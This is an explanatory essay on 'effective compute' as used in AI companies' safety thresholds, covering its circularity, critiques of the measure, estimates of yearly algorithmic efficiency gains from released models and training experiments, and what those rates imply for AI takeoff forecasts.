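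OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the first to reach the highest threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was already under way. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a rule that wouldn't depend on effective compute either.

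### Why the measure is partly circular

Anthropic's 2025 definition makes the circularity easy to see, because it starts from how well a model performs. The formula E = A × C looks as if it starts from compute instead, but A is itself a ratio with C at the bottom:

E = A × C = (f₀⁻¹(P) / C) × C = f₀⁻¹(P)

Here P is the model's measured performance and f₀ is the reference recipe's scaling curve. Because C cancels, anyone who has a finished model's score and the reference curve can calculate the model's effective compute without knowing its training compute.

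Effective compute is therefore a performance score converted into the FLOP that older methods would need to reach the same score. Schools use "reading age" in a similar way. A seven-year-old who reads as well as the average ten-year-old has a reading age of ten, so children with higher reading ages read better by definition. Similarly, "more effective compute brings more capability" is true by definition if "capability" means the score used for the conversion.

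### Larsen's objection

Thomas Larsen objected to the companies' use of the measure in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He argues that effective compute depends on the benchmark, the scale and the reference date. In their 2023 policies, he says, Anthropic suggested a metric but didn't specify the baseline techniques or the scale, and OpenAI specified none of these.

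The benchmark matters because some improvements show up on one test and not on another. People often calculate effective compute from perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. Letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't improve its perplexity, but it improves performance on many tasks. InstructGPT's further training had a similarly uneven effect. Larsen adds that future systems might be better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts. Their effective compute would then go up or down depending on the test.

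His example for scale is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose scaling curves aren't parallel. If effective compute is measured in FLOP using 2016 methods and the LSTM curve flattens, switching to transformers at a very large scale could count as a millionfold gain, even if the difference in capability is small.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Say the old recipe's loss at first falls by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute, but later by only 0.01. A new recipe lowers the loss by 0.06 at the same compute. On the steep part of the old curve, that is worth 0.3 OOMs, or a factor of 2. On the flat part it is worth six OOMs, or a factor of a million. (Reading ages have the same problem. If average reading scores hardly change after 16, a teenager who reads slightly better than average might have a reading age of 40.)

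A small fall in loss could still come with a large gain in ability. Only a test of the ability can show whether it does, and the factor of a million adds no information to the test's result.

If the old curve is flat, a safety policy that relies on it would mostly waste effort on testing. A fourfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a fall in loss of only 0.006, compared with 0.12 on the steep part, so the company would have to test constantly. A metric that misses real gains is more dangerous, because the company might not test when it should. Anthropic's calendar rule gave some protection against this.

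Anthropic's 2025 definition partly answers Larsen. It specifies which kinds of tasks count, and if the baseline is the last fully tested model, as seems to be intended, the old curve never gets very out of date. Statisticians similarly update the base year of a price index. But if the baseline keeps changing, multiplying the successive gains no longer gives the compute that the original recipe would have needed.

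Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly than translate them into effective compute. A company could run thorough tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark such as MMLU or GPQA, instead of after every doubling of effective compute. These benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions and are cheap to run. Larsen recognizes that a benchmark is easier to game than a FLOP count, but effective compute has the same weakness, because a company could make its model do badly on the chosen metric and then claim that its effective compute hadn't grown.

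This proposal stops working as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. If "5%" means five percentage points, no later model can trigger the rule once one scores 96%. Equal gains in score also don't always reflect equal gains in capability. A company could use loss instead, as in the loss-based limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, but loss doesn't capture the gains from written-out reasoning.

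A commenter asked Larsen why companies shouldn't just use actual FLOP, which are a relatively simple matter of fact. Larsen replied that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same FLOP can have very different capabilities, and that thresholds should track the risks as closely as possible. He added that both measures share a weakness, because nobody can predict what a model trained on 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP will be able to do, and a dangerous ability might appear within a single fourfold step.

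### How much the circularity matters

By definition, a model with a given effective compute matches the reference recipe at that amount of compute on the chosen test, apart from errors in measurement or in the reference recipe's scaling curve. It takes evidence to show that the model's own recipe has the same multiplier at other scales or on other tests, or that effective compute predicts abilities that weren't used to calculate it.

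One could check the last of these by calculating a new model's effective compute from its loss, then predicting its coding score from a curve of older models' scores against effective compute. If the new model's effective compute is 3×10²⁶ FLOP but it codes only as well as the curve predicts for 10²⁵, the prediction is off by about 1.5 OOMs of effective compute.

The evidence so far gives little support for using a single multiplier. Training experiments have found different gains at different scales, and InstructGPT's gains varied enormously between tests. With its sixfold margin, Anthropic tried to predict dangerous abilities from effective compute in practice, but it couldn't do so with confidence. It did believe that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, which made rough predictions good enough for its purposes.

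The circularity is not a problem for deciding when to test a model, because the company wants to know whether the model has become much better, and a performance score measures that. It is a problem when someone cites growth in effective compute to explain why a model improved, because that growth was calculated from the improvement.

The best defence of effective compute is that physical compute, C, can be measured without knowing the model's test scores. It depends on how many chips a company used, how fast they ran and for how long. A company can also do the calculation in reverse by estimating A from earlier training runs, multiplying it by the compute planned for the next run, and using the old curve to predict how good the new model will be. This prediction isn't circular, because it could be wrong. Davidson made his forecast in a similar way, estimating future software progress from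 past progress without waiting for the models' scores.

Another good reply is that separating the causes of progress is still useful. If a model's score rises from 60% to 70%, the score doesn't show whether the improvement came from more chips or better ideas. Anthropic's figure of 35-fold growth a year comes with a breakdown. If training compute stopped growing and the other two factors continued as before, effective compute would still grow 8.4-fold a year, though they might not continue as before, because researchers also need compute for experiments. The breakdown also depends on the test. C is the same whichever test is used, so switching to one that shows a bigger gain makes algorithms look more important without changing the contribution of compute.

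These replies seem to justify using effective compute for forecasts over a few OOMs, if the forecaster states the test and the reference recipe. They are much weaker for forecasts over ten OOMs, because those forecasts require a curve that nobody has measured.

### A new paradigm and "years of progress"

Under a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organization, Davidson and a commenter discussed whether, in an extreme case, a major paradigm shift could bring massive progress without a significant increase in effective compute. The commenter found this confusing because if capabilities have gone up, then effective compute has gone up by definition. The commenter wondered whether Davidson meant that no amount of compute would be enough in the old paradigm.

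Davidson replied that the new paradigm could bring more than ten years of AI progress at the 2020 to 2025 rate. Effective compute, measured by the old paradigm, would grow by more than ten orders of magnitude. But algorithms within the new paradigm might become only slightly more efficient. In his example, each doubling of compute in the new paradigm increases capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today.

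With these figures, a tenfold increase in the new paradigm is 3.3 doublings. Each doubling is worth three OOMs of old compute, so the tenfold increase is worth about ten OOMs. Suppose the old recipe and the first recipe of the new paradigm do equally well at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers then make the new recipe ten times more efficient and train another model, again on 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Effective compute in old-paradigm FLOP | Effective compute in FLOP of the first new recipe |
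|---|---|---|
| First model of the new paradigm | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Model with the improved recipe | 10³⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Increase | 10 OOMs | 1 OOM |

Both are right, because the commenter used the old paradigm as the reference recipe and Davidson used the new one. The improvement and the training compute are the same in both columns. But nobody could check the figure of 10³⁵, because the old curve would have to continue for ten orders of magnitude beyond the starting point. If it levels off before then, no amount of compute is enough under the old paradigm, as the commenter suggested.

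Another way to measure the improvement is in "years of progress". One year of progress is how much AI improved in an average year of some reference period, such as 2020 to 2025. If AI gained about one OOM of effective compute a year in that period, the improvement in the table equals ten years of progress. Davidson also considers a different definition, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, reasonable.

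This unit is easier to imagine than 10³⁵ FLOP. People can compare a new model with its predecessor and judge whether the difference resembles that between models released a year apart in the reference period. But they still have to choose the period and decide which improvements are equally large. A five-year period also contains no example of ten years of progress, so large values are extrapolations here too.

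The companies' newer thresholds use units of this kind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. By July, Anthropic was comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it had seen over at least three generations of models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

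OpenAI's threshold measures progress in model generations. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or provided a way to tell whether two releases are equally large steps. The post recommends instead requiring OpenAI to stop once an independent body finds that its models have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two months.

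## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency from released models

Forecasting effective compute requires a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency. Ideally, researchers would train old and new recipes side by side at full scale, but hardly anyone could afford to. Most estimates therefore come from models that companies and academics have already released. For each model, researchers need the release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of how good it is.

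*The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, the low estimate compounds to 81-fold and the high one to about 13 million-fold.

### The cheapest model at each level

The direct method is to pick a level of performance, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than every model before it. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic axis and release date on the other, shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls.

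Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Score to reach | Models that reach it | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
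| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median over all levels is 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Much of the difference comes from the level at 45, and without it the weighted average would be about 25-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute about a week later, too soon for recipes to have improved that much.

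A commenter on the post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both used a lot of compute, had caused the high estimates. When Scher removed both models, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method was unreliable because its results depended so much on choices that shouldn't matter.

Even so, Scher and the commenter made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65.9 in September 2025 with about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected some model to reach 65 a year later with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter expected it to take about a thirteenth. Scher's overall guess is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

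These figures measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat another developer's result falls. A takeoff model requires an estimate of how much the best AI model would improve if its developers had better methods but the same compute. Catch-up is probably faster than this kind of progress, because later developers know that the result is achievable and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match.

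### A scaling law that shifts with time

The statistical method uses all the models at once, whatever their performance. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by each model's loss on standard collections of text. They assumed that

L = L₀ + u/(N·e^(nt))^α + v/(D·e^(mt))^β

Here L is the loss, t is the time in years, and N and D are parameters and training data as before. L₀ is the loss that no amount of training can remove (most versions of the fit set it to zero, because the data barely constrained it). At t = 0 this is an ordinary scaling law. After that, effective parameters grow at the rate n and effective data at the rate m. Fitting the equation to the observed losses gives n, m and the other constants. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + m) years.

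Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this equation and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, the compute requirement halved every 6.1 months. The median halving time over a range of variants was 7.5 months, or about a 3-fold reduction a year, and this is the figure people usually quote.

The interval around the estimate by Ho and colleagues has widened. They first gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for efficiency to double, or about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After a recalculation with updated data, Epoch AI now lists the interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study, which is close to the original range.

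Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold total gain. Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Variants in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted the left-out models almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether better algorithms only shift the scaling curve or also make it steeper.

### One scale for many benchmarks

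Loss in predicting text leaves out much of what people now use AI for. Benchmarks are closer to real use, but models often reach the top score on one within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI keeps the results up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in units that are easier to read.

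Each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = σ(s(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is large if the questions are similar in difficulty, because scores then rise from near 0 to near 100% over a small range of capability.

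Ho, Denain and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared errors of the predictions plus a small penalty on extreme values. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, because overlap links the tests. Models between GPT-2 and today's models in capability have taken both easier and harder tests, so a chain of comparisons connects the two. Comparing them directly on one test would show little, because GPT-2 would get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and today's models would get nearly everything right on the tests suited to GPT-2.

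The scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. The size of its unit is also arbitrary. Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%.

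The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, with a speedup around April 2024. This trend is not built into the fit, which uses neither release dates nor training compute. A single capability number misses some differences between models. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

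### Separating efficiency from compute

To work out how much of this rise came from better recipes, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability is a straight line in the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = k·ln C + b

The slope k is how much capability each increase in compute brings. The intercept b stands for the quality of the recipe. If k stays the same, a better recipe has a higher b, and its line runs parallel to the old one. The calculation then has three steps:

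1. Estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.
2. Calculate b = θ − k·ln C for the other models. Among the most capable models at each time, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert this into compute. If b rises by 0.297, the same capability requires ln C to be lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. That is a factor of e^1.77, so the compute requirement falls about 6-fold a year.

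The answer is very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20-fold. If compute contributes less to capability, better recipes must have contributed more, and each unit of b is also worth more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. They also tried several other approaches:

| Approach | Yearly gain | Range |
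|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from LLaMA families, models with the highest b | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct method | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

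Estimating k from all models uses far more data but biases the estimate, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. A line fitted through all of them is therefore too steep, which makes the estimated gain from recipes too small. Including the date in the regression is meant to separate the two effects, but it can't do this reliably because compute and recipes improved together.

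### What the straight line assumes

The circularity enters through b, which is the part of a model's capability that the line doesn't account for. The capability scores don't depend on compute, but b does. If extra compute adds less capability at large scales than the line implies, recent models will get too low a value of b, and progress in recipes will look slower than it was. Slow progress along a straight line could produce exactly the same scores as fast progress along a flattening one. The direct method avoids this problem because it compares models of similar capability and needs no line. Its median of 10-fold is only slight reassurance, because the range is 2 to 400.

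Better recipes may also change k, in which case the scaling curves aren't parallel and the gain depends on the amount of compute. Say k rises from 0.16 to 0.20, so that the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, and the two recipes do equally well at 10²² FLOP. The old recipe would then need 3.2 times as much compute to match the new one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and 5.6 times as much to match it at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that reused the new recipe with ten times the compute would seem to have made it 1.8 times more efficient without changing it. If compute then stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too. Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't have enough leading models at different scales to check for this, but training experiments suggest that the effect can be large.

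### Other estimates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon instead of a benchmark index. This is the length of task, in the time it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the time horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute made it 2.8 times longer. They then assumed that better recipes act just like extra compute:

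growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Solving for the third growth rate from the first two, which are known, gives about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. The exponent 0.45 has the same role as k in the benchmark index, and it comes from only two model families. The fit also levels off a little for the largest models.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at the same rate for every capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in math the limit kept rising. If better training recipes raised performance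 on everything at a given amount of compute, the limits should have risen on all six.

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. His own guess, which he says might change from day to day, is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This counts all training compute, including post-training, which follows pretraining and shapes how a model reasons and acts.

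Two comparisons in the same review point to a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which works out to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10-fold a year would make the newer recipe about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe from changes in architecture alone, and thinks better data and gains that grow with scale probably explain a lot of it.

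*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of the lower estimates, all with halving times between six and eight months. One is based on pretraining loss, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is derived from the falling price of running models. These are different quantities, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

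The leading companies mostly don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to leave out important models or guess. Guesses are a particular problem for the direct method because it picks out the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so it tends to select models whose compute researchers have underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

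**Differences between labs.** The equation in the 2024 study treats all labs as equally efficient at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this can bias the result in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of it to the data, so progress in methods looks too slow. If labs with worse methods use more data to compensate, progress looks too fast.

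Whitfill's evidence suggests that the published figure is too high. The 2024 fit has an exponent for data of about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that keep the recipe fixed. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it might be nine times too high. Correcting the overall rate by that factor would reduce it from 3-fold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

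Whitfill ran simulations with the study's real dates and dataset sizes, setting the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when labs with better methods tended to use more data and 93% when they tended to use less. Both estimates depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much labs differ.

Developers do seem to differ a lot in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates a separate efficiency for each developer. Differences between developers account for 14% to 34% of the variation in performance between models, while progress shared by all developers accounts for only 3% to 10%. Shared progress still raised effective compute 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids Whitfill's objection by measuring k within model families, where the recipe is the same,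 but this leaves it with only 12 models.

Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. This is a gain of more than 30-fold only for a developer who already has BERT. Anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models, which would take 103% of the compute used to train BERT alone.

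Scher thinks estimates of catch-up can include distilled models, because the teachers already exist and people will use them. Including them is misleading for takeoff, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing abilities without helping anyone train a better model than the teacher. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the distilled models they knew of. Putting them back changed the result only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but companies often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have been in the data all along.

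The compute figures mostly cover pretraining, but the benchmark scores include gains from post-training, so the effect of the extra compute looks like greater efficiency. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in the data, though Grok 4 used much more. The 2024 study instead leaves out the gains from post-training, which can be large. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about 10-fold on some science and math tests.

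Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. One of Scher's checks compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. But it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, so some of the compute saved in training was instead used to run the model.

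If developers tune models to particular tests, scores rise faster than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results AI companies had published and from benchmarks the companies had ignored. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend, at least if the ignored benchmarks test similar abilities.

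### What the rates mean for takeoff

Davidson's best guess was that AI would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100%. The table shows how long that increase would take at different rates of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, first with constant training compute and then with training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures. Both cases assume that AI does none of the research.

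| Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency alone | With growing training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10 years | 4.2 years |
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | 5.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

Raising efficiency growth from 3-fold to 10-fold halves the time if efficiency alone grows, but cuts it by only a third if training compute grows as well. The 60-fold row is of minor interest because that figure is for catch-up. The middle column assumes that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate without bigger training runs, which is doubtful if many gains depend on scale. All these rates come from text prediction, benchmarks or software tasks, but the gap is defined by the share of all cognitive tasks, and nobody has measured efficiency on that.

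The rate of efficiency gains matters even more once AI does the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. One condition is that each doubling of research effort must more than double the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute. This depends on how efficiently AI runs, so Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models and the rest to three estimates of training efficiency. One of those three, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, is just 9% a year.

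The estimated efficiency gain was 2.5-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92. Research staff had been growing at a rate of 0.86, so the ratio of the two rates was 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. If running AI became more efficient as quickly as Ho thinks training does, at 10-fold a year, the ratio would be 2.7. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It did so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

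## Training experiments comparing old and new methods

Nobody has used the training recipes of 2017 with today's compute, so released models can't show how good those recipes would be at that scale. Researchers can get part of the answer by training models with old and new recipes, using the same amounts of compute for each. The few who have tried this found innovations that save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

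### LSTMs against transformers

The most detailed experiments are by Gundlach and colleagues, who wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for language models. They began with ablations. An ablation removes one improvement from a modern recipe and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, the savings were modest:

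| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| "Rotary" encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function, SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05-fold |

The savings from separate changes also don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four post-2017 changes together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, but multiplying the results of undoing each change separately implied a factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved. Multiplying published gains therefore tends to overestimate algorithmic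 efficiency.

Ablations at one small scale accounted for less than a tenfold gain, so the team studied the effect of increasing compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. The team trained both on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

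The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 26 times as much to reach a better one. Epoch AI places these two comparisons at about 10¹⁵ and 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. A transformer with the 2017 components had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the transformer's steeper curve seems to come from its basic design rather than later refinements.

### How the gain grows

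A power law through the two measurements shows what this implies for larger runs. Compute rose 30-fold between them, and the gain rose from 6.3 to 26, so the exponent is ln(26/6.3)/ln(30), or about 0.42. The gain therefore grows roughly as C^0.42:

| Training compute | Gain of the transformer over the LSTM | |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3-fold | measured |
| 3×10¹⁶ FLOP | 26-fold | measured |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 110-fold | extrapolated |
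| 10²⁰ FLOP | 780-fold | extrapolated |
| 10²³ FLOP | 14,000-fold | extrapolated |

Every row uses the same recipes. A lab could go from the second row to the last by buying more chips, without any new ideas, and its algorithmic efficiency relative to the LSTM would rise more than 500-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted whole curves instead of two points and got a similar slope. The removable part of the error fell with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The gain then grows as compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, by the formula for curves that aren't parallel.

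Their full estimate, which includes some innovations they didn't test, is 21,400-fold for the largest runs of 2025, at around 10²³ FLOP. Most of this comes from two innovations. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 846, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for nearly another factor of 10. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

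Gundlach and colleagues calculated this second gain from Hoffmann's scaling law instead of training models to measure it. They worked out how much compute Kaplan's older rule wastes. The two rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Kaplan's falls further behind Hoffmann's as compute increases. The mistake did little harm when Kaplan's team made it, but it wasted more compute every year as training runs grew.

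The two innovations account for 91% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They multiply efficiency by about 8,500, and everything else combined multiplies it by about 2.5.

If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, a gain proportional to C^0.42 grows 1.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts of the network. The efficiency gain of such a model over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as training runs get bigger, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. These fitted curves are further evidence of the reference-recipe problem.

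### How far the extrapolation reaches

The two measurements are 1.5 orders of magnitude apart, and the extrapolation continues for another 6.5. The transformer runs went up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the LSTM runs stayed under 10¹⁷. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the extrapolation heroic and says the project was short of compute. (The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type introduced in 2017.)

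Small errors in the slopes matter a lot when extrapolating this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Droppo and Elibol measured exponents in 2021, on speech rather than text, that differ by much less. With their ratio of 1.18, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be just under 400-fold instead of 14,000-fold.

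Some of the LSTM's disadvantage could also come from poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or even change the slope.

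The transformer's introduction in 2017 provides a rough check on the fitted curves, a little beyond the measured range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the curves imply a gain of about 91-fold at the amount of compute used then. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead used the original translation results and estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold. The best earlier system for translating English into French had used 7.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, and a small transformer did at least as well with 3.3×10¹⁸, a 23-fold reduction. A larger transformer matched a group of older models that had used 52 times as much compute.

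Translation isn't the same as predicting text, and the older systems weren't all LSTMs, so I wouldn't expect exact agreement.

The real saving was already smaller than the fitted one just two orders of magnitude past the LSTM data. The evidence that transformers gain more at larger scales is fairly good, but the figure of 14,000 could easily be too high by a factor of ten or more.

### Innovations that need scale and innovations that don't

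Sanderson and colleagues sort innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones, or even hurt them. To test the distinction, they trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. In the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) gives the size as about 165 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the full GPT-2.

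Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, three compute-independent innovations, together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. FlashAttention is a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Some of the 3.5-fold gain may therefore not be a saving in FLOP.

The compute-dependent innovations made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. One of them, multi-query attention, saves memory, which rarely limits small models. These results are consistent with a large gain at full scale but don't demonstrate one. Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results, such as the translation figures, for the large gains.

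They also compared DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better with about 2.8 million hours of GPU time, an 11-fold reduction from the 31 million hours Llama used on more powerful chips. Josephson notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent, so the reduction is not clear evidence that good ideas can replace compute. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and far fewer chips than Meta, but still enough to benefit from those innovations.

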